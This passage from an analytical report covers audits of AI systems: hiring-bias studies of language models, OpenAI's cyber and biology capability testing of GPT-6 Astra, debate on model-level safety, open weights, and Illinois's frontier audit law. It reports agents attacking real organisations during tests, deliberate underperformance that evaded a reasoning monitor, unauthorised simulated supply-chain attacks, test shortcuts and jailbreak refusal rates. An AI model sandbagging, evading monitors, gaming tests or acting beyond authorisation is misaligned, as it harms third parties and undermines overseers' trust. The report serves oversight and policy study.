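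Anthis and colleagues then consider *fairness across many contexts*, where different uses call for different treatment of the same fact. A lender should ignore an applicant's gender, but a doctor may need to know a patient's, and a model helping someone write an email about a dispute at work may need to understand the role of gender in it. If a developer removed every characteristic that is sensitive in some context, the model would become useless for many tasks. The developer would instead have to change how the model treats gender in lending without changing how it treats gender elsewhere, which Anthis and colleagues call "infeasible with current methods".

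This step depends on the state of the technology, and research has already weakened it. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) describes an experiment that edited the internal activity of four open models while they screened résumés. Karvonen and Marks found a direction in each model's activity for race and another for gender by comparing its average activity on texts that differed in that characteristic. During screening, they moved the activity to the midpoint along those directions, so that it no longer distinguished the groups along them. Gaps in interview rates that had reached 11 percentage points typically fell below 1 point, and always below 2.5. Scores on a general knowledge exam fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

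A vendor could apply such an edit when the model screens applicants and leave the model unchanged for medical uses. But the vendor would need access to the model's internals, which it does not have if it rents a closed model. Karvonen and Marks also tested only Black and white candidates and only men and women, so their results do not show whether the method works for age, disability or many groups at once.

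Finally, fair components can make an unfair system when combined, as with the résumé parser that looks unbiased on its own. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a résumé filter and a video assessment would each pass 50 men and 50 women. Each has an impact ratio of 1.00. But if 40 men and only 10 women pass both, the ratio for the whole process is 0.25. Certifying a component as fair, including the model inside a hiring tool, therefore does not guarantee that the whole system is fair.

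Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that their claims "were not developed mathematically" and that new definitions of fairness might avoid the problems. They also leave open how far a model could partly satisfy the existing definitions. Their argument is a good reason not to certify a model as fair for everyone in every use, but it falls short of showing the "impossibility" in the paper's title. It also doesn't rule out testing a model for one use on one population, which they recommend.

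### Language models that screen applicants

None of the tasks in the RUTEd study involved hiring. A regulator could reply that a model-level test for hiring tools should use résumés. Several teams have done this by giving a model the same résumé under different names, a method economists have long used on human employers. Their results depend heavily on which model they tested, what else was in the instructions and what they asked the model to do.

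*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* used 24,024 pairs of candidates for about 6,000 real job postings and asked each model whether to advance a candidate to a phone screen. GPT-3.5 advanced candidates with typically white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with typically Black names, compared with a gap of 1.6 points in an earlier field experiment on large US companies. GPT-3.5 was the only model from before 2024 tested, so the claim that older models favoured white applicants rests on one example. Among the later models, the largest gaps were 3.01 points in favour of Black names and 5.80 points in favour of women.

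Whether a gap of this size would show up in New York's ratios depends on how selective the employer is. If a tool advances 60 per cent of one group and 57 per cent of another, the ratio is 0.95. If it advances 10 and 7 per cent, the ratio is 0.70. A 3-point gap falls below the four-fifths threshold only when the favoured group's selection rate is under 15 per cent, and the model's developer doesn't set that rate.

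The gap can also change with the employer. Karvonen and Marks began with simple tests that included an instruction not to discriminate, and found almost no bias. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With text from Meta's page, Mistral Small's gap went from 2 percentage points to 11 in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

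Asking those three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap. Telling them to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates brought it back, though this test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly everyone. A vendor who had tested only one of these configurations could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about the others. Reading the models' reasoning would not have revealed the bias either. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and the reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Their résumés all came from information technology, so the gaps may differ in size for other occupations, but for an audit it matters more that the results changed with the configuration.

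The wording of a job posting can have a similar effect. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models with postings worded in different ways. The models gave women lower scores when postings used assertive language, and stressing cooperation partly reversed this. Language that hinted at excluding some groups lowered the scores of non-white candidates much more. Its effect sizes were 0.65 to 0.76, compared with 0.31 for women and assertive language, on a scale where 1 means that the two sets of scores do not overlap. However, the effect came mainly from an explicit label stating the candidate's group. Few real résumés have one, so the effect on ordinary applications is probably smaller.

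Tests on the same candidates can give different results depending on the question asked. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models read every version in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert with fairness training. The models estimated a salary, suggested jobs and wrote a short recommendation. The study planned about 1.5 million requests in total.

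Every model gave the male versions higher average salary estimates in both roles, by 1.0 to 2.8 per cent. The kinds of jobs the models suggested differed much less, though they suggested management slightly more often for men. The recommendations described women in warmer and less assertive terms, mostly because Keita and colleagues had used words such as "decisive" in the male résumés and "empathetic" in the female ones.

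Those added words also affected the salary estimates. In a follow-up with 300 résumés and four of the models, Keita and colleagues varied the words separately from the name, title and pronouns. In the recruiter role, a male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate by 1.2 to 1.5 per cent in three models and had no clear effect in GPT-4o-mini. In the expert role, they had a clear effect in only one model. The masculine words raised the estimate in every case. The overall gap therefore exaggerates how much these models respond to gender alone, although real résumés often contain such words.

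The salary results are hard to combine with those of *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* into a single bias score. That paper found that a DeepSeek model advanced women 2.12 percentage points more often than men. In the recruiter role, the DeepSeek model that Keita and colleagues tested estimated a salary about $1,200 higher for a man, even when the descriptive words were the same. The comparison is imperfect because the versions and prompts differ, but an auditor who looked only at interviews might conclude that DeepSeek's models favour women, when the pay results suggest the opposite.

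### When many employers use the same model

The best argument for testing the model itself is that a fault in a widely used model recurs at every employer that relies on it. Different human recruiters make different mistakes, so an applicant whom one firm wrongly rejects may succeed at the next. But if both firms use the same software, the second may repeat the first one's mistake. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, after the practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can destroy.

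Kleinberg and Raghavan set out the theory in 2021. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) summarises it as showing that firms that share an algorithm may hire weaker applicants than firms that each use their own, less accurate method. The same paper describes a later model in which sharing an algorithm hurts firms but makes applicants better off on average, though this doesn't help applicants whom every firm rejects.

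*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) looked for the effect in real decisions, using records from pymetrics, a vendor whose software scores applicants on how they play a set of online games. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022.

Overall, the software recommended 58.3 per cent of white applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. Bommasani and colleagues then examined each position separately. About 11 per cent of the positions with enough data had a ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants and a gap too large to put down to chance. These positions received about 26 per cent of Black applicants' applications. An audit that pooled data from all the vendor's customers, as New York allows, would have missed these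 disparities.

Of the people who applied to ten positions, the software also recommended against 4 per cent every time, which is more than chance would produce. In a simulation, applicants had to submit 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1 per cent, whereas ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent. This is partly because 42 of the vendor's models served more than one company. By contrast, when Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed the field experiment on large US companies, they found that employers rejected applicants much as if they had decided independently.

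The pymetrics software was not a language model, its shared component belonged to the vendor, and employers could still interview someone it did not recommend. The study is therefore strong evidence for looking beyond a single employer, but only indirect evidence for auditing general-purpose models.

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) address that question more directly. They asked ten language models from different developers to choose between two candidates for jobs in 76 occupations, changing one candidate's apparent race, gender and age. They gave each model 121,600 choices. They tested the models before and after post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave as they want.

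Post-training made the models better at choosing candidates who matched the job. It also made them agree more, and the share of candidates whom all ten models rejected rose from 5.6 to 17.3 per cent. An employer would want some of this agreement, because a weaker candidate should lose to a stronger one whichever model decides. But the share rejected by all ten ranged from 12.2 to 21.7 per cent across demographic groups, mainly because of age. After post-training, the models were 3.6 per cent less likely to choose older applicants, and eight of the ten had moved in that direction.

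For one family of models, Bone and colleagues traced the age bias to the stage of training that uses examples of good answers. The same stage improved the matching of candidates to jobs the most. An employer or vendor could not have found this from the outside, and only the developer could change the training. However, the candidates were synthetic and all ten models were small enough to run on a single chip, so the results may not hold for the largest commercial models.

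Having several competing models on the market may not protect job applicants much from any one model's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to agree even when they are wrong. An audit of a single model or hiring tool would not reveal this. Auditors would have to run the same applicants through many models and count those whom every model rejects.

### What a model-level test can detect

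A paired test changes only the name on a résumé, so it can show that the name caused a different decision. New York's impact ratios cannot isolate the cause in this way because the men and women who apply to a real employer also differ in experience and qualifications.

Model tests can also find gaps too small for any one employer to notice. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* detected a gap of 0.61 percentage points in GPT-4o-mini. Among a few hundred applicants, that gap would be indistinguishable from chance, but across millions of applications it would affect thousands of people. Testers can also check for age bias by changing an applicant's graduation date, even where employers hold no usable data on age.

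The most practical use of these experiments is probably to compare versions of a model. A developer could run the same résumés through an old model and its replacement, and warn vendors if the results changed. For example, the race gap in OpenAI's models reversed between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini and was no longer measurable in GPT-5.4-mini.

A test that finds bias in a model is more useful than one that finds none. If a model marks down older applicants across many occupations and several ways of asking, every vendor that uses it for hiring should check for the same bias. If the model shows no gap, a vendor still has to repeat the test with its own instructions and its customers' job postings and cut-offs.

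## Testing a frontier model for dangerous capabilities

Testing the model alone is the usual way to look for dangerous capabilities, which do not depend on any one employer or product, though it reveals little about bias in hiring. Testers try to bring out as much of the model's ability as they can.

OpenAI assessed GPT-6 Astra and concluded that it had crossed a danger threshold that none of the company's earlier models had reached. It released the model with restrictions in September 2026.

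### How OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra for cyberattacks

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the company's policy on capabilities that could lead to severe harm. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, with thresholds called High and Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's testing and safeguards, names three cyber disasters that the company wants to prevent: an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of the financial system that costs billions of dollars. A malicious user might cause one of these. The model might also cause one by acting without permission, which can happen while the developer is still using it internally.

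According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of these conditions:

- without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-defended critical systems, and build working attacks on them
- given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish

The testers began with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic marking. One of them, ExploitBench, contains 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, Astra received the source code, a short description, the fix and ordinary debugging tools, but no example of a working attack. It had five attempts and could earn partial credit, and it scored 100 per cent.

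That score is less impressive than it looks, because information about the flaws was already public. In one task Astra failed to build an attack on the assigned flaw, then recalled a different flaw and succeeded with that. OpenAI then built a second benchmark from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded 31.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the same family, 5.5 per cent. The second benchmark is better evidence of what Astra can do with a flaw it has never seen, but the two are scored differently, so the drop from 100 to 31.5 does not measure how much Astra had relied on memory.

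OpenAI's experts also tested whether Astra could find an unknown flaw in a real product, which neither benchmark required. They gave it a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. Astra had the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents, helpers that a model can direct in parallel. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results but could not offer ideas or steer the work.

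Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack. It succeeded against the public version after another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary account within 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the makers and did not name the products.

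Irregular, an outside security company, reached a slightly different conclusion. It set Astra 226 challenges on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none of the seven hardest. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports no successful attack on a target with all its defences in place.

This result is awkward for the Critical classification because both conditions mention hardened systems. OpenAI described its browser and operating system as hardened too, so the two companies may have used the word differently. Irregular's test also differed from OpenAI's in allowing no access to the public internet. The first condition requires success against "many" systems without giving a number, and OpenAI's own experts describe two. The classification is therefore a judgement based on several kinds of evidence, and OpenAI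 seems to have leaned towards caution. To confirm the classification, an auditor would first need a definition of "hardened".

In August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards, and it confirmed the classification on 1 September. After an internal advisory group made a recommendation, the company's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient for release. The public version refuses most requests to build attacks, while a limited set of organisations can use more of Astra's cyber abilities for defensive work through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests and decided to release the model, and it has published only a summary of its report on the safeguards.

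### Comparing a model with human experts

OpenAI defines its cyber threshold by what a model can do, without a human score to beat. For a rough human comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks on a company network, a 32-step exercise. No defenders respond to the simulated attack, so completing it is easier than breaking into a well-run company.

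In biology, OpenAI compares its models with people. A model reaches the High threshold if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Four tests cover laboratory troubleshooting, on the theory that most novices lack hands-on knowledge. In three of them, the threshold score is roughly what only the top fifth of experts reach. In the other, shown in the third row of the table, it is the score obtained by taking the experts' most common answer to each question.

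| Test | Questions | Threshold | Astra | Astra, with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published laboratory procedures | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Obscure practical knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished laboratory procedures | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

In the third test, whether Astra reaches the threshold depends on how refusals are counted. Its score is equivalent to 38 correct answers out of 60, and the threshold is 48, or 80 per cent. It declined to answer 16 of the other questions fully. OpenAI counts those as correct, because a model that refuses may still be able to answer, which raises the total to 54. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores, which would make the result 38 out of 44, or 86 per cent. To reach 48, Astra would have needed to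 be able to answer ten of the 16 refused questions correctly, and the refusals do not show whether it could. Testers can avoid the problem by using a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse. OpenAI used one in its tests for the Critical biology threshold.

Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds, and as a precaution OpenAI treated it as High. Answering written questions better than most virologists does not show that the model could guide a novice through months of laboratory work, and OpenAI accepts that studies in real laboratories might change its conclusion. The samples of human experts were also small (36, 19 and 12 people). Astra fell short on all four current tests for the Critical threshold, which involves helping an expert to create a new threat. OpenAI describes the thresholds on those tests as preliminary and based them partly on a survey of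 14 outside experts.

### Why the tests examine the model

A developer cannot know in advance who will attempt an attack, or through which product. The vendor of a hiring tool won't see attacks made through a coding assistant built on the same model. OpenAI expects some users to split an attack into steps that look harmless separately and spread them across several accounts, products and tools, so a vendor that sees only one step has no reason to object. The developer has a better chance of connecting the steps, but only if it can tell one vendor's customers apart, so OpenAI lets vendors attach an identifier to each end user's requests.

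A developer also cannot undo the release of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make the model work. Once they are published, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall the copies, so a test after publication is too late to prevent their spread.

Testing the model is also cheaper than testing each product built on it, because one assessment can serve thousands of products. The expert-led work on Astra required specialists in browser and operating-system security, and SecureBio needed versions of the model that ordinary customers cannot get. EU law already requires developers of the most capable models to carry out this kind of testing.

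### What the result depends on besides the model

If OpenAI had ended the browser test after 24 hours, it would have recorded a failure. The effort that testers allow can also change which of two models looks more dangerous. On a set of 869 hacking challenges, GPT-6 Sol did better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol when both produced similar amounts of text. When allowed to produce much more text, the older model reached the higher maximum score, 30.3 per cent against 22.1 per cent. A report that gives only one score per model doesn't show this difference, which matters because an attacker with money to spend can choose the larger allowance.

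Test results also depend on the tools a model is given, and realistic tools make the test itself more dangerous. AISI gave its agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. In July 2026, some of these agents acted against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI has since tightened that access, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Tighter controls protect outsiders, but they may lead testers to underestimate what a less careful attacker could do.

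Access and safeguards can have a larger effect than either. With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of tasks that involved building a proof-of-concept attack, which defenders use to confirm that a flaw is real. With Daybreak Blue access, it completed 92 per cent. For exercises in which security staff attack their own systems, the figures were 7.4 and 76.9 per cent. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5 per cent of another set of advanced cyber requests, because OpenAI still blocks work outside the programme's purpose. Anthropic likewise released one underlying model under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

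Developers therefore need to run capability tests with the safeguards off, to find out what the model could do if they failed, and safeguard tests with them on, in which people try to get round them. Four private companies tested Astra's safeguards and found no bypass that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own searches did find several bypasses that helped with building attacks, and the company then tried to fix those bypasses. Safeguards also vary with how users access the model. For example, OpenAI does not apply its monitor for unauthorised actions in one of the interfaces that vendors use. An auditor who reports on "Astra's safeguards" therefore has to state which interface and which class of user the report covers.

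Whether a model has dangerous capabilities can change after it is tested. OpenAI describes its test results as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, because better instructions, further training, longer runs or new supporting software could bring out more. A vendor could make some of these changes without the developer's knowledge.

A model might also hide what it can do. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the models' written reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of Astra's deliberate wrong answers, but nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably. Astra was following instructions, so this does not suggest that it held back in the real assessment, but a low score is now weaker evidence of safety. High scores can also mislead. The Decoder's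 *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in one study attempted shortcuts instead of solving the tasks as intended.

### Capability and risk

A model's capabilities are what it can do under given conditions. They affect risk, which is how likely harm is and how bad it would be. Risk also depends on how many people want to cause harm, whether the safeguards stop them, how good the targets' defences are, and what attackers could have done without the model.

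Safeguards can greatly reduce the number of successful attacks without changing the model's capability. Suppose 1,000 people want to use a model for an attack, the safeguards stop 99 per cent of them, and a fifth of the rest get past their target's defences. Two attacks would succeed, compared with 200 without the safeguards.

Evidence about safeguards needs the same care, because even a refusal rate above 90 per cent would by itself be poor protection against a persistent attacker. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of one set of hostile cyber prompts written to get past a model's refusals, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. If each prompt were an independent attempt, someone who tried ten would still have about a 59 per cent chance of getting at least one past Astra. This is not an estimate of the danger, because real attempts are not independent and the public version has filters in addition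 to the refusals.

Estimates of risk can rise for reasons unrelated to capability. Anthropic had rated the risk of a model causing catastrophic harm by acting against its developer's intentions as "very low". It raised the rating to "low" when it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

How a model tends to behave is a separate question, and the answer also varies with the test. OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and left a forbidden shortcut available. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its safeguards off, tried to use the shortcut in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. But in AISI's simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Both findings can be true because the scenarios differ, but neither shows that Astra is better or worse behaved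 in general.

### Is safety a property of the model?

If risk depends on so much outside the model, tests of the model may examine the wrong thing. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar argument in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, which deals mainly with misuse. Their central point is that a model lacks the context to tell good uses from bad ones. A phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a harmful link, may read like any other message about a deadline. The harm is in the page behind the link, which the model never sees, so the model could rule out writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

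They apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. Much of the information is already on the internet, and the hard parts are obtaining materials, growing cells and spreading the agent. Most of the questions an attacker would ask are about biology in general, so making a model unable to ever help an attacker would also make it unable to help with any bioengineering.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences should be outside the model, as email scanners are. They make exceptions for content that is harmful whoever asks for it, such as sexual images of children. They still want model testing, led by outsiders, to give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. Developers have a reason not to look for powerful attacks, because a developer that builds one with its own model, and can't prevent others from doing the same, has to admit that it is knowingly releasing a hacking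 tool.

Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about AI and law, replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). O'Keefe agrees with some of the essay but argues that the best way to make AI safer is sometimes to change the model, and sometimes to change the surrounding system or the setting in which people use it. Choosing among these takes judgement, and in O'Keefe's view blanket statements that rule one out don't help.

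O'Keefe's claim is easier to defend because it is weaker. It requires only that some changes to a model make misuse harder while everything else stays the same. Astra's training appears to be one such change. In a test without its outside filters, Astra responded safely to 99.8 per cent of severe biological requests, compared with 94.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals of harmless requests rose modestly, from 1.1 to 2.2 per cent. OpenAI chose the requests and defined a safe response, so the figures don't show how many real attacks the training would prevent, but they are hard to reconcile with a literal reading of the title of Narayanan and Kapoor's paper.

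The argument about missing context has held up better than the title. Astra went from 2.4 to 92 per cent on the same kind of task mainly because OpenAI had vetted the people asking. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) similarly argues that the same request can be harmless or harmful, and that any filter based only on content will obstruct legitimate users while letting some attackers through. It proposes checking who users are, for instance through the institution they work for.

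An incident in July 2026 showed how safety filters can hinder legitimate users. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. When Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate, the filters on leading commercial models blocked their work (MINT Lab, 2026), so they turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model they could run themselves.

Other parts of the essay are more dated. A model that writes one email has little context, but an agent that carries out an attack has access to the target, the tools and the results of each step. It therefore has more information for deciding whether to stop, although it still can't confirm that the target's owner gave permission. Narayanan and Kapoor also reported that open models added little cybersecurity risk from automated searches for flaws. That judgement was about the models of the time and shouldn't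 be extended to models that can attack a current browser unaided. They did recommend assessing each kind of misuse separately on current evidence, so revising that judgement in light of newer results is consistent with their method.

Their prediction about incentives was only partly right. OpenAI did build demanding attack tests and published an alarming result. The prediction assumed that a developer could only admit such a finding, but OpenAI could restrict access and still sell the model. A developer that plans to publish its weights doesn't have that option, so it may have a stronger incentive not to look for such results.

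Narayanan took the argument further in a 2025 conversation in Asterisk, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, saying people should assume every model will be capable of escaping and copying itself. Someone who already assumes the worst has less need for a capability test. But hospitals and power companies can't prepare for every possible attack at once, and they can learn from a test which attacks have become practical and roughly when.

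On balance, recent evidence supports O'Keefe's modest claim, as well as Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation of why refusals alone can't separate attackers from defenders. Neither position is a reason to audit the application instead of the model. The identity checks, account bans and monitoring that make up for the context the model lacks are outside the model, but in Astra's case the developer runs them, not a downstream vendor.

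### Models that anyone can download

All of those controls depend on users reaching the model through its developer, but users can run their own copy of an open-weight model. AISI points out that the developer then permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model, and that people with the weights can often undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. But open weights also let an organisation keep its data private, adapt the model to its needs and rely on a version that no supplier can change, and some safety research requires access to the weights.

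In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It thought its tests slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. AISI's later *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that, on three new simulated networks, an open-weight model matched a closed one released in June. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had published the open model's weights in November, so the gap was about five months.

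If a similar gap persists, abilities like Astra's could be freely available by spring 2027. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that with safeguards off, both models broke into its hardest simulated network in every completed run, even though no weaknesses had been deliberately planted in it. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The main value of restricting Astra may therefore be the time it gives defenders.

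Some supporters of open development want the law to concentrate on applications. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), for example, favours regulating high-risk uses because controls on models could concentrate power in a few companies. The essay also argues that when more people can work with a technology, more of them can find and counter threats. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 is a small example. Regulating applications works for a bank or an employer, which regulators can identify and penalise. But an attacker can run a downloaded model without a vendor, which leaves no application for an auditor to examine.

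Any test that could affect the decision to publish a model therefore has to be done before publication. Testing should also cover versions with refusals removed and versions with further training, because users will make both. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* proposes assessing more capable models in more depth before deciding whether they are safe to release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also looks for a middle way between full openness and full closure, and pairs openness with spending on society's defences. According to AISI, no current technique guarantees that an open-weight model is safe, though combining several can reduce the risk.

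A testing duty may not bind a developer in another country. A government can still test the model after publication, as AISI did with GLM-5.2, and warn the organisations most likely to be attacked.

### Moving the test to the application

Some vendors should run capability tests on their own products. If a company connects a model to hacking tools or laboratory equipment, or gets permission to loosen the safeguards for its customers, the product may be able to do things that the developer never tested. The vendor's test should measure what the product adds to the model and check that only the intended users can get access to it. A company that sells a résumé screener has little reason to run such a test, because its customers have easier ways to reach the same model.

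Vendors' tests would be a poor substitute for the developer's. Each vendor would examine its own product after the model was already in use, and attackers could choose the product with the weakest controls or go to the developer's service. Few vendors could afford weeks of expert work, and most would have no access to the model's full reasoning or to a version that doesn't refuse requests. A good result might then show only that the safeguards held, without showing what would happen if they failed.

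For closed models, audits should test capabilities at the developer, test the developer's safeguards for each kind of access it offers, and add application tests where a vendor supplies new tools or relaxes the controls. Vendors should also have to report serious misuse to the developer, since they may see it first. With open-weight models, there is much less responsibility to divide between developer and vendor, because a vendor can test and protect its own copy but can't affect anyone else's.

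## Illinois's annual audits of frontier developers

Outsiders can check a closed model's safeguards only through the developer that runs them. In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require such a check every year, under its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The audits begin in 2028 and apply to companies that train very large models. The auditor examines the company, mainly to see whether it follows its own published safety rules, and doesn't have to test the model.

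### Which companies need an audit

Under the Act, a frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ operations. The audit duty applies to a "large frontier developer", a company that trains such a model and, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A frontier developer with revenue of $400 million must publish basic facts about its model and report serious incidents, but does not need an auditor.

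A company that earns billions from a hiring tool built on someone else's model doesn't need an audit either, because it did not train the model. It is less clear whether a company needs one if it fine-tunes a frontier model it downloaded. The definition adds the computation in the original training run to any fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", but it does not specify whether the same company must have done both.

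Both thresholds are much easier to check than New York City's question of whether a tool "substantially assists" an employer's decision, but neither measures danger directly. A small model could be dangerous, and so could a model from a company with little revenue. From January 2027 large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency, which can fine them $1,000 for each day they fail to file. The agency will publish a list of the companies that have filed. An outsider who finds no audit report on a developer's website can use the list to look up whether the company should have one, which job applicants in New York cannot do.

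A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts to train a frontier model, whether or not it releases the model. A large developer that keeps its only frontier model for its own staff therefore still needs an audit.

### What the auditor has to conclude

The Act requires an audit of compliance with "this Section", meaning Section 10, which covers the developer's safety framework, its reports on new models, its regular summaries to the state of risks from internal use, and a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so an auditor could find a developer compliant even if it had punished an employee for raising safety concerns. The law firm Cooley describes the audit more broadly, as a check of compliance with the whole Act, and so does *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues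 for the law firm Skadden.

The framework is a published document that explains how the developer manages catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
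- a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the precautions that follow, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer must also comply with the framework, and checking that it does is the largest part of the auditor's work.

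Suppose a developer promises in its framework that no model above a certain cyber threshold will reach customers until an outside firm has tested the model's safeguards. The auditor would find out when the model crossed the threshold, when the firm tested the safeguards, what it found and who approved the release. The auditor would use the results of capability tests as evidence but would not have to repeat the tests.

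The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" and explain any material deviation. The report must also contain a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether the developer has appointed senior people to carry out the framework and given them enough authority. This assessment may be the most useful part, because a company can have a good written procedure but nobody with the authority to stop a profitable release.

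The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including full versions of anything the developer published with redactions. The developer can require the auditor to read these materials on the developer's premises and take no copies. Even so, the auditor is in a much stronger position than New York's bias auditors, who depend on vendors' goodwill.

Illinois gives the auditor less help in reaching a judgement. The Act does not define "substantially", and it tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditing has such standards, built up over decades, but frontier AI auditing has no settled equivalent. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that even the standards for how developers should work with outside assessors are nascent. The first auditors will have to choose much of the method themselves, so two competent firms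 could reach different conclusions about the same company.

### Who pays the auditor and who reads the report

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting experts in the safety of frontier models. New York, by contrast, sets no qualifications for its bias auditors.

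New York is stricter on one point, because it bars anyone who helped develop or distribute a tool from auditing it. Illinois does not expressly bar auditors from auditing a framework they helped write. Nor does it define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a large consulting contract would count. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, but Illinois requires neither. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the company they audit, and Illinois does not require any such payment arrangement.

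Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the state Attorney General. It may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why. Officials who ask for the report also receive a redacted version. The audit provisions give them no right to an unredacted copy, but lawmakers seem to have expected them to obtain one sometimes, because the Act exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public-records requests.

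Developers will have reasons to redact heavily. Cooley warns companies that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and that the findings could serve as evidence in lawsuits.

Only the Attorney General can sue under the Act. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include skipping the audit and failing to follow the framework. An unfavorable audit report is not itself a violation, although the conduct it describes may be. For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, so the prospect of publicity will probably deter violations more than the fine will.

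### If the framework is weak

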